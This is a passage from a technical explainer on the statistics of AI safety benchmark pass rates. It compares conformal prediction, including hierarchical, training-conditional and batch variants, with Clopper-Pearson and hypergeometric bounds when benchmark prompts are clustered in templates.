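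Mouzouni's proof doesn't rule this out, because it averages over calibration sets and concerns a level that the analyst fixes before calibration, whereas the reliability level comes from the calibration data. The 1/(n + 1) limit on the gap also requires scores without ties, and here nearly all the scores are 1.

The standard lower limit in the table is the Clopper-Pearson limit, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. It is the pass rate at which a model would have exactly a 5% chance of passing at least as many items as it did. With 500 items and a true rate of 95%, the limit exceeds the true rate in about 3% of repetitions. For small samples, it is much lower than the reliability level. If a model passes 48 of 50 spot checks, the reliability level is 94.1% and the Clopper-Pearson limit is 87.9%.

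For x passes in n items, the Clopper-Pearson limit and the reliability level both come from the distribution Beta(x, n + 1 − x). The limit is its 5th percentile, and the reliability level is its mean, x/(n + 1). For the 474 passes on GSM8K, the mean is 94.6% and the 5th percentile is 92.9%. Reporting the mean as a lower bound is the same as reporting a Clopper-Pearson limit with about 52% confidence.

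Mouzouni also recommends an ordinary estimate with a confidence interval for accuracy, and conformal sets for judging individual questions. But the sets missed their 90% coverage target on three benchmarks, reaching 70.7% on HumanEval. When a model never produced a right answer, no set made from its answers could contain one, so a valid set would have had to include every possible answer.

On safety benchmarks, taking the most frequent answer can also hide harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to an item four times out of ten, the item would count as a pass because most of the answers are safe, even though four in ten users would get the harmful one.

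### Guarantees that hold for most calibration sets

The ordinary conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a stricter guarantee, known as training-conditional, for split conformal prediction with independent items. It has two levels besides α. One is E, the highest error rate on future items that the analyst will tolerate. The other is δ, the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a higher error rate than E. The guarantee holds if

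P(Bin(n, E) ≤ J) ≤ δ, where J is α(n + 1) − 1, rounded down,

and Bin(n, E) is the number of errors in n independent trials that each go wrong with probability E. If the scores have no ties, the guarantee holds only under this condition.

With 1,000 calibration items, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, J is 49 and the smallest E that meets the condition is about 6.2%. So at least 95% of calibration sets lead to prediction sets that cover at least 93.8% of future items. Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder formula, E = α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which guarantees only 91.1% coverage here. Duchi (2025) has since given new arguments for such guarantees in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*.

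Anyone who needs 95% coverage with 95% confidence can run the method at a stricter level, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. With 1,000 items, the threshold has to be the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st.

This guarantee is useful when the outcome is a number. Suppose a grader gives each response a harm score from 0 to 100, and the 962nd smallest of 1,000 scores is 31. The analyst can then state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future responses will score 31 or lower. Here the analyst chooses the share, 95%, and the data determine the cut-off, 31. For a pass rate, however, the definition of a pass fixes the cut-off in advance, and the share is unknown.

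### The dispute over Clopper-Pearson

Like the makers of safety benchmarks, engineers who certify robots and control systems run a system many times, record each run as safe or unsafe, and want to bound the probability of failure.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derived bounds of this kind for robots in simulation, partly with tools from conformal prediction. They assume that the simulator matches reality and that the runs are independent. They also use the bounds to build acceptance tests, which accept an unsafe robot with probability at most δ. They describe their interval for the failure probability as "analogous to the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval".

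In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) read Vincent and colleagues as claiming that training-conditional conformal prediction reduces to Clopper-Pearson when every result is a pass or a failure. Coppola and Mazo disagree. They argue that training-conditional conformal prediction doesn't bound a failure rate at all, and that engineers should use Clopper-Pearson or a similar method directly.

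Coppola and Mazo's counterexample has only two calibration items. If the true failure rate is b, both items pass with probability (1 − b)², both fail with probability b², and otherwise one passes and one fails. They set α to at least 2/3, which is extremely lenient but keeps the arithmetic short. The prediction set is {pass, fail} if both items fail and {pass} otherwise. J is 1, so Vovk's condition gives a confidence of E². If E is 90%, the guarantee is that at least 81% of calibration sets lead to an error rate of 90% or less.

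Suppose the true failure rate is 95%, and one calibration item passes and the other fails. The set is then {pass}, and an analyst might conclude with 81% confidence that the failure rate is at most 90%. This conclusion is false every time an analyst draws it about this model. The guarantee still holds because both items fail in about 90% of repetitions, and the set is then {pass, fail}, which covers every outcome. Coppola and Mazo argue that the method reaches its stated confidence by giving this trivial answer often enough. They confirmed the pattern in simulations with 50,000 pairs of calibration items for each of 99 values of E.

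The example shows that the range from 0 to 90% isn't by itself a confidence interval for b, but it doesn't show that the guarantee is useless for bounding b. The analyst draws the false conclusion in only about 10% of repetitions and draws no conclusion in the rest. If drawing no conclusion counts as reporting the range from 0 to 100%, the reported range contains the true failure rate about 90% of the time, which is more than the guaranteed 81%. Every confidence procedure sometimes leads to false conclusions, and it is valid as long as this happens rarely enough.

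With levels fixed in advance, the conformal guarantee amounts to one acceptance test. For the benchmark, with α and δ both at 0.05, we declare a pass rate of at least 93.8% if the model passes 951 or more of the 1,000 items, and otherwise declare nothing. If the true rate is below 93.8%, the chance of making this declaration is at most 5%. The test is valid but wastes information, because the declared bound is 93.8% whether the model passes 951 items or all 1,000.

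An analyst can build a similar test for any other rate:

| Claimed pass rate | Passes needed out of 1,000 | Result with 960 passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93.8% | 951 | accepted |
| At least 94.8% | 960 | accepted |
| At least 95.0% | 962 | not accepted |

The highest rate that the model's 960 passes support is about 94.8%, the Clopper-Pearson limit. Statisticians call this procedure inverting a family of tests. Reporting the highest supported rate doesn't raise the error rate here, although choosing the best result from many tests usually does. The limit can be higher than the true rate only if the model wrongly passes the test for its true rate or for one just above it. The chance of that is at most 5%, whichever rate the analyst reports.

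Vovk's condition gives the same limit. With 960 passes, the smallest α that gives {pass} is 41/1,001, which makes J equal to 40, the number of failures. The condition then gives an E of 5.2%, and so a pass rate of at least 94.8%. This is how a conformal derivation can arrive at the Clopper-Pearson limit. But Coppola and Mazo are right that Vovk's theorem alone doesn't justify the derivation, since it requires the analyst to choose α and E before seeing the calibration data. They criticise a 2024 paper on neural controllers by Albert Lin and Somil Bansal for breaking this rule. The justification has to come from inverting the tests, and it doesn't extend to the reliability level, which is simply 1 − α, or 95.9%, without the binomial calculation.

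Vovk compared the two approaches in 2012. The usual bound on a classifier's error rate uses the actual number of errors on held-out data, while the conformal guarantee uses roughly αn, the number of errors expected at the chosen level. Vovk wrote that researchers had found the held-out bound "surprisingly difficult to beat". For a pass rate on independent items, there is little reason to use a conformal method instead, because Clopper-Pearson is simpler, needs no score function and uses the exact count.

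### Exchangeable items are not enough

The training-conditional guarantee and Clopper-Pearson both need independent items. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that if the items are only exchangeable, the calibration scores may not come to resemble future scores, however large the sample.

When results are exchangeable but dependent, coverage can vary widely between calibration sets even if the average is as guaranteed. As an extreme example, suppose we shuffle a list of 1,001 results that contains exactly 50 failures, calibrate on the first 1,000 and predict the last one. The results are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. In 5% of shuffles, the last result is a failure. The calibration set then contains 951 passes, and the method returns {pass}, which is always wrong. In the other 95%, the calibration set contains 950 passes, and the method returns {pass, fail}, which is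 always right. Average coverage is therefore 95%, but coverage is zero for 5% of calibration sets. If the items were independent, coverage would be at least 93.3% for 99% of calibration sets.

Templates cause a less extreme version of the same failure. Suppose the benchmark again has 50 templates with 20 wordings each, and the model fails every wording of a bad template and passes all the others. It reaches 951 passes whenever the benchmark contains at most two bad templates. If slightly more than 6.2% of the templates in the supply are bad, the true pass rate is just under 93.8%. The acceptance test for a rate of at least 93.8% should then wrongly accept the model at most 5% of the time, but it does so about 39% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson limit fails for the same reason if the analyst applies it to all 1,000 items as though they were independent.

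### Predicting the human rating of one response

Conformal prediction is a natural choice for questions about a single response. Suppose a language model judge has graded a response, and a developer wants to know what rating people would have given it. Calibrating on human ratings gives an interval for that rating, and the interval allows for mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, built such intervals for ratings from 1 to 5. They used the judge model's probability of giving each rating to predict a range for the human rating, then adjusted the range using calibration items that people had rated. They compared nine conformal methods and three judge models on summaries and reasoning problems, with a target of 90% coverage. For each dataset, they used half the items for calibration and half for testing, and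 averaged the results over 30 random splits.

The intervals were more informative for some rating tasks than for others. When GPT-4o mini judged whether summaries were consistent with their source text, one method's intervals averaged 0.69 points wide and covered 90.9% of the human ratings. When it judged the coherence of the same summaries, that method's intervals averaged 2.62 points wide and covered 89.6%. On CosmosQA, a set of about 200 reasoning items, another method covered 95.3%, but its intervals were 3.53 points wide on a four-point-wide scale, so they excluded almost nothing.

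Some of the methods missed the target, and one covered just 68.9% of the ratings on DROP, another reasoning dataset. Random splits make the calibration and test items exchangeable, so a correctly calibrated method should cover at least 90% on average. A shortfall of 21 points over 30 splits is far too large to be chance. That method, as the researchers ran it, can't have met the conditions of the guarantee, so it's worth checking coverage on held-out ratings even when a method is called conformal.

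Sheng and colleagues also adjusted the ends of the intervals to match ratings that people can give. With whole-number ratings, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3, so shrinking it to 3 alone loses no coverage. Expanding it to 2 through 4 adds the ratings 2 and 4, which can only raise coverage.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines conformal intervals from several judges by averaging their endpoints, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, even if each judge's interval has one. Liu therefore holds back a further 10% of the items, measures how far their human ratings fall outside the averaged intervals, and widens the final intervals to restore the target coverage. On datasets of about 200 items, this correction uses only about 20 items, so the coverage of a 90% interval typically varies by about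 six percentage points from one calibration set to another.

None of these studies used safety ratings, but a developer could use the same approach to decide which responses people should review. The developer might accept the judge's grade if the whole interval for a response is on the safe side of the scale, and send the response to a person otherwise. These intervals for individual responses still don't provide an interval for the pass rate. With 90% coverage and 1,000 responses, about 100 human ratings can fall outside their intervals, and all 100 could belong to harmful responses that the judge graded as safe.

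## Conformal prediction when items come in clusters

Lee and colleagues replaced exchangeability with a weaker assumption, hierarchical exchangeability, to get a guarantee for an item from a fifty-first template. The joint distribution of the data must stay the same when whole clusters are swapped or when items are reordered within a cluster. For example, swapping template 3 with template 17 or shuffling the 20 wordings of template 3 must leave the distribution unchanged, but moving a single wording from one template to the other may change it.

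When clusters are reordered, each keeps its number of items. Templates can therefore have different numbers of wordings, and the makers may even write more wordings for harder scenarios, as long as they would treat a new template the same way. If every template uses the same 20 styles, such as slang and misspellings, the analyst should shuffle the wordings within each template separately. The guarantee then applies to new templates in those 20 styles, but not to new styles.

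### The hierarchical method

Hierarchical conformal prediction differs from split conformal prediction only in how it weights the calibration scores.

1. Fit the score function on separate clusters, not just on separate items.
2. Take K calibration clusters and score every item. An item in cluster k, which has N_k items, gets the weight 1/((K + 1)N_k), so each cluster weighs 1/(K + 1) in total.
3. Give the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) to a score of infinity. It stands in for the new cluster, whose scores are unknown.
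4. Sort the scores and add up their weights, starting from the smallest score. The threshold is the score at which the total first reaches 1 − α, and the prediction set contains every outcome that scores at or below it.

With one item per cluster, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction. Lee and colleagues proved that the prediction set covers an item from a new cluster with probability at least 1 − α.

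To see why, suppose someone knew the scores in all K + 1 clusters but not which cluster was new. They could give each cluster equal weight, split that weight evenly among its items, and add the weights from the lowest score up until the total reaches 1 − α, at a score T*. Under hierarchical exchangeability, the new item is equally likely to come from any of the clusters and to be any of the items in its cluster, so it scores at or below T* with probability at least 1 − α. The analyst can't compute T* without the new cluster's scores, but replacing them with infinity gives a threshold at least as high.

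For the benchmark, K is 50 and each item weighs 1/1,020. With a pass scored 0 and a failure scored 1, the 960 passes weigh 94.1% in total, the 40 failures 3.9% and infinity 2.0%. The weight of the passes is above 90% but below 95%, so the set is {pass} at the 90% level and {pass, fail} at the 95% level. Ordinary split conformal gave {pass} at 95% from the same results because it needs only 951 passes, while the hierarchical method needs 969. The spread and concentrated arrangements still give identical sets, because the weight at infinity depends only on the number of templates and not on how similar the results are within each template.

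That weight also sets a minimum number of clusters. A 95% set can exclude an outcome only if 1/(K + 1) is at most 5%, which requires at least 19 clusters, and a 99% set requires at least 99. Adding wordings to each template doesn't lower this minimum, so with 50 templates the 99% set contains every outcome even if the model passes all 1,000 items. A benchmark the size of BioDisclose, with 24 scenarios of 20 prompts, has enough clusters for a 95% set to exclude an outcome, but that set is {pass} only if the model passes at least 475 of the 480 prompts.

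Lee and colleagues also proved an upper limit on coverage, 1 − α + 2/(K + 1), for scores that never tie across clusters. With 50 templates, a 90% set would then cover at most 93.9% of new items. Pass/fail scores do tie across clusters, so this limit doesn't apply to them. In the benchmark, the running total jumps from 0 to 94.1% at a score of 0, past the 90% target, because all the passes share that score. A model that never fails gets the set {pass}, which covers 100% of new items. Ties within a cluster are allowed, so a finely graded harm score could satisfy the condition, but a rating from 1 to 5 would not.

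### Pooling and subsampling

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, had already proposed several methods for the same problem.

Pooling averages the clusters' score distributions, giving each cluster equal weight and placing no weight at infinity. In the benchmark, passes have 96% of the weight, so the 95% set is {pass}. Dunn and colleagues proved only that coverage approaches the target as the number of clusters grows, and only for continuous outcomes. Lee and colleagues later showed that pooling is the same as running their method at the level (1 − α)K/(K + 1). A 95% pooled set from 50 templates is therefore guaranteed at least 93.1% coverage, with or without ties.

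Subsampling once means picking one item at random from each cluster and running split conformal on those items. The picked items and the new one are exchangeable, so coverage is at least 95%, but the prediction set can depend on which items are picked. In the concentrated arrangement, 48 of the 50 picked items always pass, and {pass} requires 49, so the set is always {pass, fail}. In the spread arrangement, about 40% of picks contain at least 49 passes and give {pass}, and the rest give {pass, fail}. Two analysts with the same data could report different sets, and an analyst who kept picking until {pass} came up would lose the coverage guarantee.

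Repeated subsampling makes many such picks. For each pick, the analyst computes a p-value for each possible outcome. The p-value is the share of scores, counting the new item's, that are at least as large as that outcome's score. The prediction set contains the outcomes whose p-value, averaged over the picks, is large enough. In the benchmark, the average for a failure is (1 + 2)/51, or 5.9%, so the 95% set includes failure but the 90% set does not.

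An average of valid p-values is generally valid only after it is doubled, so Dunn and colleagues could guarantee only 1 − 2α coverage, although coverage in their simulations was close to 1 − α. Lee and colleagues closed the gap between the guarantee and the simulations by showing that repeated subsampling is equivalent to running their hierarchical method on resampled clusters. With enough picks, repeated subsampling gives nearly the same threshold as the hierarchical method.

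A fourth method, double conformal, sets a limit within each cluster and then another across clusters, allowing half the error at each stage. For a 95% set, each stage needs at least 39 values, so templates with 20 wordings each can't produce a useful set.

Lee and colleagues compared four of these methods on simulated numerical data with a coverage target of 80%. They ran 500 trials in each of two settings and used half the clusters for calibration.

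| Method | Coverage and width, 10 calibration clusters of 2 | Coverage and width, 50 calibration clusters of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 85.5%, 5.42 | 81.3%, 3.84 |
| Pooling | 76.6%, 4.36 | 79.5%, 3.69 |
| Subsampling once | 81.8%, 4.82 | 80.5%, 3.85 |
| Double conformal | 89.4%, 5.75 | 96.3%, 6.34 |

With 50 calibration clusters, the first three methods barely differ on average, but the results of subsampling once vary more with the random pick. Dunn and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on a single dataset with 100 groups, and the lower end of its 90% interval ranged from −3.7 to −1.2. They recommended pooling for users who can accept approximate coverage, and repeated subsampling for those who need a guarantee. The hierarchical method now offers the stronger guarantee without random picks. Subsampling once remains useful when the makers chose cluster sizes in a way that wouldn't carry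 over to a new cluster, because it doesn't need the sizes to be exchangeable.

### Why ignoring clusters barely changes average coverage

If an analyst overlooks the templates and runs ordinary split conformal at the 90% level, the threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores. The hierarchical method would use the same threshold at a level of 901/1,020, or 88.3%. Its theorem therefore guarantees average coverage of at least 88.3% for an item from a new template, however strongly the wordings of a template agree. At the nominal 95% level, the same calculation gives 93.2%.

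These figures are worst cases. When scores don't tie between templates, average coverage at the 90% level is 90.0% if all items are independent and 90.2% if all wordings of a template have the same score.

The same clustering that barely changes average coverage can multiply the variance of the pass rate by 20. Average coverage depends on how one new item ranks among the others, and leaving out its 19 template-mates can shift that rank by only a few places in 1,020. The variance of the pass rate depends on how much whole benchmarks differ. The threshold is too high when a benchmark has too many bad templates and too low when it has too few, but these errors largely cancel out in an average over many benchmarks.

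Errors that cancel out on average still make coverage vary more between benchmarks. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives the exact distribution of coverage when all items in a cluster have the same score. In that case, 1,000 items in 50 templates give the same distribution as 50 independent items. At the 90% level, coverage has a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 independent items. The middle 90% of benchmarks would have coverage between 82.6% and 96.0%, instead of between 88.4% and 91.5%.

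Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proved a formula for the cases in between. With many independent clusters of m items each and scores that don't tie, the variance of coverage is approximately

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)c),

where p is the target coverage, n is the number of items, and c is the correlation between two items of a cluster in whether they fall below the threshold. This is the usual design effect, applied to "below the threshold" instead of "passed".

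The correlation c can be very different from the correlation between the scores. Noonan scored 11,873 reading questions, grouped by the 1,204 paragraphs they were about. Within a paragraph, the correlation between scores was about zero, but the correlation between whether each score fell below the 90th percentile was 0.064. The value of c can also change with the threshold. In another test, Noonan drew whole documents containing about 1,000 sentences in total. These were equivalent to 217 independent sentences for a threshold at the median and 621 for one at the 95th percentile. An analyst therefore has to estimate c at the threshold in use.

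Clustering can be severe in data from language models. Noonan analysed 25,028 partial answers to 500 questions, each answer with an estimated probability of success. For a threshold near the 89th percentile, the answers carried about as much information as 1,300 independent ones. That figure comes from scores with small random numbers added to break ties, for which clustering raised the standard deviation of coverage by a factor of about 4.5. The original scores took only nine values, and clustering raised their standard deviation of coverage by just 9%. A small effect on tied scores is therefore not evidence that the items are independent.

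With pass/fail results, coverage equals the true pass rate if the prediction set is {pass} and 100% otherwise. Suppose 8% of all possible templates are bad, meaning the model fails every wording of them, and the true pass rate is 92%. At the 95% level, ordinary conformal prediction returns {pass} for any benchmark with at most two bad templates. This happens for 23% of benchmarks, and the resulting sets cover only 92% of new items, even though average coverage is 98.2%, well above the 95% target. With 1,000 independent items, fewer than one in a thousand benchmarks would produce such a set. The hierarchical method reduces the 23% to about 8%, but its guarantee is also only an average over benchmarks.

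Noonan also gives a guarantee for individual benchmarks that needs no estimate of c. For scores without ties, it raises the threshold enough that coverage reaches the target in, say, 95% of benchmarks. But with 50 equal-sized templates, even using the highest of the 1,000 scores as the threshold guarantees only 82.6% coverage. This bound is loose, because picking one score from each template gives 50 independent scores, and the highest of those already guarantees 94.2% with the same confidence.

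The 88.3% calculation depends on clusters of equal size. Suppose instead that one template supplies 960 items, all passes, and 40 other templates supply one item each, all failures. Ordinary conformal prediction returns {pass} at the 95% level, although the model failed 40 of the 41 templates. The hierarchical method gives the 960 passes a combined weight of 1/42, or 2.4%, and returns {pass, fail}.

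### Predicting a new template's pass rate

An analyst can also treat each template's pass rate as a single outcome. The benchmark then has 50 outcomes, and if the templates are exchangeable, ordinary split conformal applies without weights. Using the template's failure rate as the score gives a prediction interval for the pass rate on 20 wordings of a new template, running from a lower limit up to 100%.

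In the concentrated arrangement, 48 failure rates are 0 and two are 100%. At the 95% level, the threshold is the 49th smallest failure rate, which is 100%, so the pass-rate interval runs from 0 to 100%. At the 90% level, the threshold is the 46th smallest, which is 0, so the pass-rate interval contains only 100%. In the spread arrangement, the pass-rate interval is 95% to 100% at both levels.

Both results for the concentrated arrangement are correct. A new template will almost certainly have a pass rate of either 0 or 100%, and a 90% interval can be valid without covering the bad templates. But a developer who reported "exactly 100%, with 90% coverage" would badly mislead readers about a model that fails completely in some scenarios. More templates wouldn't move the interval towards the average pass rate of 96%. If 4% of possible templates are bad, a very large benchmark would give an interval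 of exactly 100% at the 95% level and 0 to 100% at the 97% level.

An evaluator who has tried a few wordings of the new template can make a more specific prediction. The evaluator can't simply add those results to the calibration set, because a template with four known results isn't exchangeable with templates that have 20. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by removing a randomly chosen calibration template and assigning its number of wordings to the new template. Only the untried wordings then need weight at infinity. The method also uses some of the known results in each template to forecast the rest. It assumes that a template's wordings are independent draws and that the number of wordings is unrelated to the results.

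For the benchmark, suppose an evaluator has tried four wordings of a new template. The method uses two wordings of each template to forecast the results of the others, and each score is the distance between a result and its forecast. In the concentrated arrangement, the forecasts are always right, so every calibration score is 0. If all four known results agree, scores of 0 have 98.2% of the weight. The 95% set is therefore {pass} if the new template passed all four times and {fail} if it failed all four. Without those four results, the hierarchical method could only return {pass, fail}.

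When each cluster consists of repeated answers to one prompt, a prediction set can have good average coverage and still be wrong most of the time for some prompts. Lee and colleagues developed a stricter version of their method for this case. It uses the smaller score from each pair of answers to the same prompt, because the probability that both scores exceed a threshold is the square of the probability that one does. This limits the average squared error rate to α². For a 90% set (α = 0.1), the ordinary guarantee allows up to half of prompts to have error rates above 20%, while the stricter one allows at most a quarter.

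The stricter version can need far more data, since a 90% set requires at least 99 prompts instead of nine. It can also produce much wider intervals. In forecasts of a simulated weather system, it widened the average interval from 1.49 to 1.58 for the near future, where errors were fairly even across starting conditions, and from 10.4 to 22.0 for the more distant future, where they were very uneven.

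### Sampling designs that support the guarantee

For invented templates, hierarchical exchangeability is only an assumption. Survey researchers can often avoid such an assumption by drawing their samples at random from a list. In *Design-based conformal prediction*, Wieczorek (2023) worked out which sampling designs support a conformal guarantee for a unit picked at random from the same finite population.

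| Sampling design | Conformal method with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample of items | Ordinary conformal prediction |
| Items drawn with replacement, with known but unequal probabilities | Conformal prediction with weights based on those probabilities |
| Simple random sample of clusters, then of items within each | Dunn and colleagues' subsampling methods |
| Clusters drawn with unequal probabilities | None as of 2023 |
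| Separate random samples from each category | A separate conformal set for each category |

Wieczorek tested the cluster design on data from 6,153 California schools, repeatedly drawing 24 districts and predicting a school's academic score. With a target of 80%, average coverage again differed little, at about 80% when the analysis ignored the districts and about 81% when it picked one school per district. The 88.3% calculation doesn't apply here because the districts varied widely in size.

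Building a separate prediction set for each category guarantees coverage within every category, but each category needs enough clusters. AgentHarm has ten tasks per category, which is too few for a 95% set to exclude any outcome. A category's 90% set is {pass} only if the model passes all 40 items in that category.

Large government surveys sample people by cluster and category, with unequal selection probabilities, and some people don't respond. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) adapts conformal prediction to such surveys and uses it to predict cholesterol levels in the current US population from earlier data. The method weights past respondents to match today's population. It assumes that people in the same demographic group have roughly equal chances of selection, that nonresponse depends only on the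 group, and that the relationship between cholesterol and the other measurements hasn't changed. Because the weights are estimates, the guaranteed coverage is below the target by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow.

The method is for surveys with clusters, but Lee, Jung and Hong assume that people's values are independent within each demographic group. They warn that coverage may suffer if neighbours strongly resemble each other. Different wordings of one template usually resemble each other, so the method doesn't solve the problem of template clusters.

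Evaluators could meet Wieczorek's conditions for clusters by listing several hundred scenarios, picking 50 at random, and then picking wordings for each at random from a larger set. Random selection would justify the guarantee, but only for the listed scenarios and wordings.

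## Predicting the pass rate on the next set of items

Suppose the makers of the 1,000-prompt benchmark plan a second release, with 20 wordings of each of 50 new templates, and a developer wants to know what the same model's pass rate on it will be. That pass rate is a future outcome, so conformal methods can predict it. A set of future items is called a batch. If 19 earlier releases existed, an analyst could treat each release's pass rate as one result and run ordinary split conformal prediction at the 95% level. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification*, recommend this approach when past batches are available. With only one earlier release, the prediction has to come from the templates inside it.

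### Dividing the failures between two releases

The simplest case is a model that passes or fails each template whole and has passed all 50 so far. Let T be the number of bad templates in the two releases together. If the 100 templates are exchangeable, every way of dividing them into two groups of 50 is equally likely. The probability that all T bad ones land in the second release is then

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × …, with T factors.

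The probability that the first release has no bad templates is 5.9% for T = 4 and 2.8% for T = 5. At the 95% level, the analyst rules out every total for which this probability is 5% or less, which leaves totals of up to four. Because the first release had no bad templates, the second has at most four. The predicted failure rate is at most 8%, and the pass rate is at least 92%.

The same reasoning works when some past templates have failed. With n past templates, m future ones and T failures in total, the number of past failures X follows the hypergeometric distribution:

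P(X = x) = C(T, x) × C(n + m − T, n − x) / C(n + m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The analyst adds up the probabilities of seeing as few past failures as the benchmark did, or fewer, and keeps the totals for which this sum is above 5%. In the concentrated arrangement, two of the 50 templates failed. The sum is 8.0% for a total of nine and 4.6% for a total of ten, so the second release has at most seven bad templates, and its pass rate is at least 86%.

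For any true total, the chance that the first release looks good enough to rule out that total is at most 5%. The argument doesn't use an underlying failure rate, so it requires only exchangeability, not independence.

Predicting pass/fail counts is a much older problem than conformal prediction. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) traces it back to Laplace in 1774. According to *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021), Thatcher based a method on the hypergeometric distribution in 1964, because how a known total of failures divides between two samples doesn't depend on the failure rate. The terminology was still unsettled then, and Thatcher wrote of a "confidence limit for the prediction" although Proschan had suggested "prediction interval" in 1953.

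### From the next release to an underlying rate

The bound depends on the size of the next release. The table gives the largest number of bad templates the 95% bound allows after a first release of 50.

| Templates in the next release | No past failures | Two past failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 (10%) | 2 (20%) |
| 50 | 4 (8%) | 7 (14%) |
| 100 | 7 (7%) | 13 (13%) |
| 200 | 13 (6.5%) | 26 (13%) |
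| No limit | 5.8% | 12.1% |

The first row is ordinary split conformal prediction for one new template. The prediction set is {pass} after no failures and {pass, fail} after two. The last row is the Clopper-Pearson limit, a standard confidence bound. When the next release is very large, its failure rate q nearly equals that of the whole supply, and 50 past templates all pass with probability (1 − q)^50. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit of q = 5.8%. With two failures, the upper limit is 12.1%, which is equivalent to the 87.9% lower limit on the pass rate of a model that passes 48 of 50 spot checks.

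A confidence interval for a rate is therefore a prediction interval for the average of an unlimited batch. A prediction interval for a finite batch is wider. If templates are independent, the difference between the past and future pass rates has variance p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). The 1/n term comes from chance variation in the first release and the 1/m term from the second, but a confidence interval accounts only for the 1/n term. With 50 templates in each release, the two terms are equal, so the usual margin for the next release is √2 times the margin for the underlying rate, or about 7.7 points instead of 5.4 in the concentrated arrangement.

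A developer who reports a 95% lower confidence bound of 87.9% shouldn't be surprised by a pass rate of 86% on the next release of 50 templates. The bound is for the pass rate across the whole supply of templates, and the rate on any one release can be lower.

### Batches with graded results

Items from the same template rarely all pass or all fail, and some benchmarks grade harm on a scale. Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2025), in *Batch Predictive Inference*, developed a conformal method for such cases. It gives an interval that contains a chosen summary of the future batch, such as the mean score, with probability at least 1 − α. The summary must depend only on the sorted scores and must never fall when a score rises. The mean, the median and the share of scores above a cut-off qualify. The gap between the highest and lowest scores doesn't qualify, because raising the lowest score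 narrows it.

Suppose three past responses have harm scores of 10, 20 and 40 out of 100, and the analyst wants a 90% upper bound on the mean of the next two.

1. Each future score has a rank, which is the position of the smallest past score at or above it, or 4 if it is above all three. The sorted ranks of the two future scores form one of ten pairs, from (1, 1) to (4, 4).
2. If no scores tie, exchangeability makes the ten pairs equally likely. The analyst keeps nine of them, dropping the pair with the largest sum, (4, 4).
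3. In each remaining pair, the analyst replaces ranks 1 to 3 with the matching past scores and rank 4 with the worst possible score, 100. The largest mean comes from the pair (3, 4) and is (40 + 100)/2 = 70, which is the upper bound.

The analyst has to choose the rule for keeping pairs without looking at the past scores. In this small example the scores make no difference, because (4, 4) always has the largest mean. With ten past scores there are 66 pairs, and keeping the ones with the smallest means could give a tighter bound, but the 90% guarantee would no longer follow because the kept pairs would depend on the data.

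With 50 past and 50 future scores, there are about 10^29 possible lists of ranks. Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban proved that the computation is intractable for summaries in general (NP-hard, in technical terms), but they found a shortcut for the mean. It counts the lists by their sum instead of writing them out. If the largest rank in a list of m ranks is a, the other m − 1 ranks are at most a and add up to the total minus a. Let N(m, b, k) be the number of lists of m ranks that are no larger than b and add up to k. Then

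N(m, b, k) = N(m − 1, 1, k − 1) + N(m − 1, 2, k − 2) + … + N(m − 1, b, k − b).

A computer can find these counts by dynamic programming, filling in a table step by step from lists of one rank. A similar table gives the largest mean among the lists the analyst keeps.

Simpler methods need far more data. An analyst could divide the past items into groups the size of the future batch and treat each group's mean as one result, but a 95% bound for 50 future templates would then require 950 past templates. Bounding each future score separately, with the 5% error split among all 50, would require about 1,000. A third method uses a concentration inequality to add a fixed margin to the past mean. With 50 past and 50 future templates, that margin is 27 percentage points.

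Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban compared their batch method with these three in a simulated medical trial, predicting the mean outcome of five or ten people from about 40 usable past results. All three simpler methods gave intervals that contained every possible outcome. The batch method gave informative intervals, but their coverage was above the target. The researchers attribute the excess coverage to the guarantee having to hold for the worst possible distribution of scores.

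The standard version of the batch method for means is a poor choice for pass/fail results. After 50 templates with no failures, it allows 29 failures in the next 50, while the hypergeometric bound allows four. This happens because the method keeps or drops lists according to the sum of their ranks. A list with 29 future scores above every past score and 21 below every past score is extremely unlikely, but its sum is unremarkable, so the method keeps it. The same researchers' version for quantiles avoids this problem. It can bound the fifth-worst score in the next release, and if that score is a pass, at most four templates fail, which matches the hypergeometric bound.

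If a judge model has scored the new responses but people haven't labeled them yet, the method of Gazin, Heller and colleagues can bound how many of the responses people would call harmful. It tests every possible combination of labels for the batch and keeps those consistent with the scores. But it assumes that the items in the batch are independent, and responses to different wordings of one template would violate that assumption.

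### How many future results a conformal set misses

Another way to reach the same bound starts from the prediction sets for individual items. The false coverage proportion is the share of a batch's results that fall outside their prediction sets. If every item gets the set {pass}, this proportion is the batch's failure rate. The ordinary conformal guarantee keeps the average proportion at or below α, but the proportion in a particular batch can be much higher.

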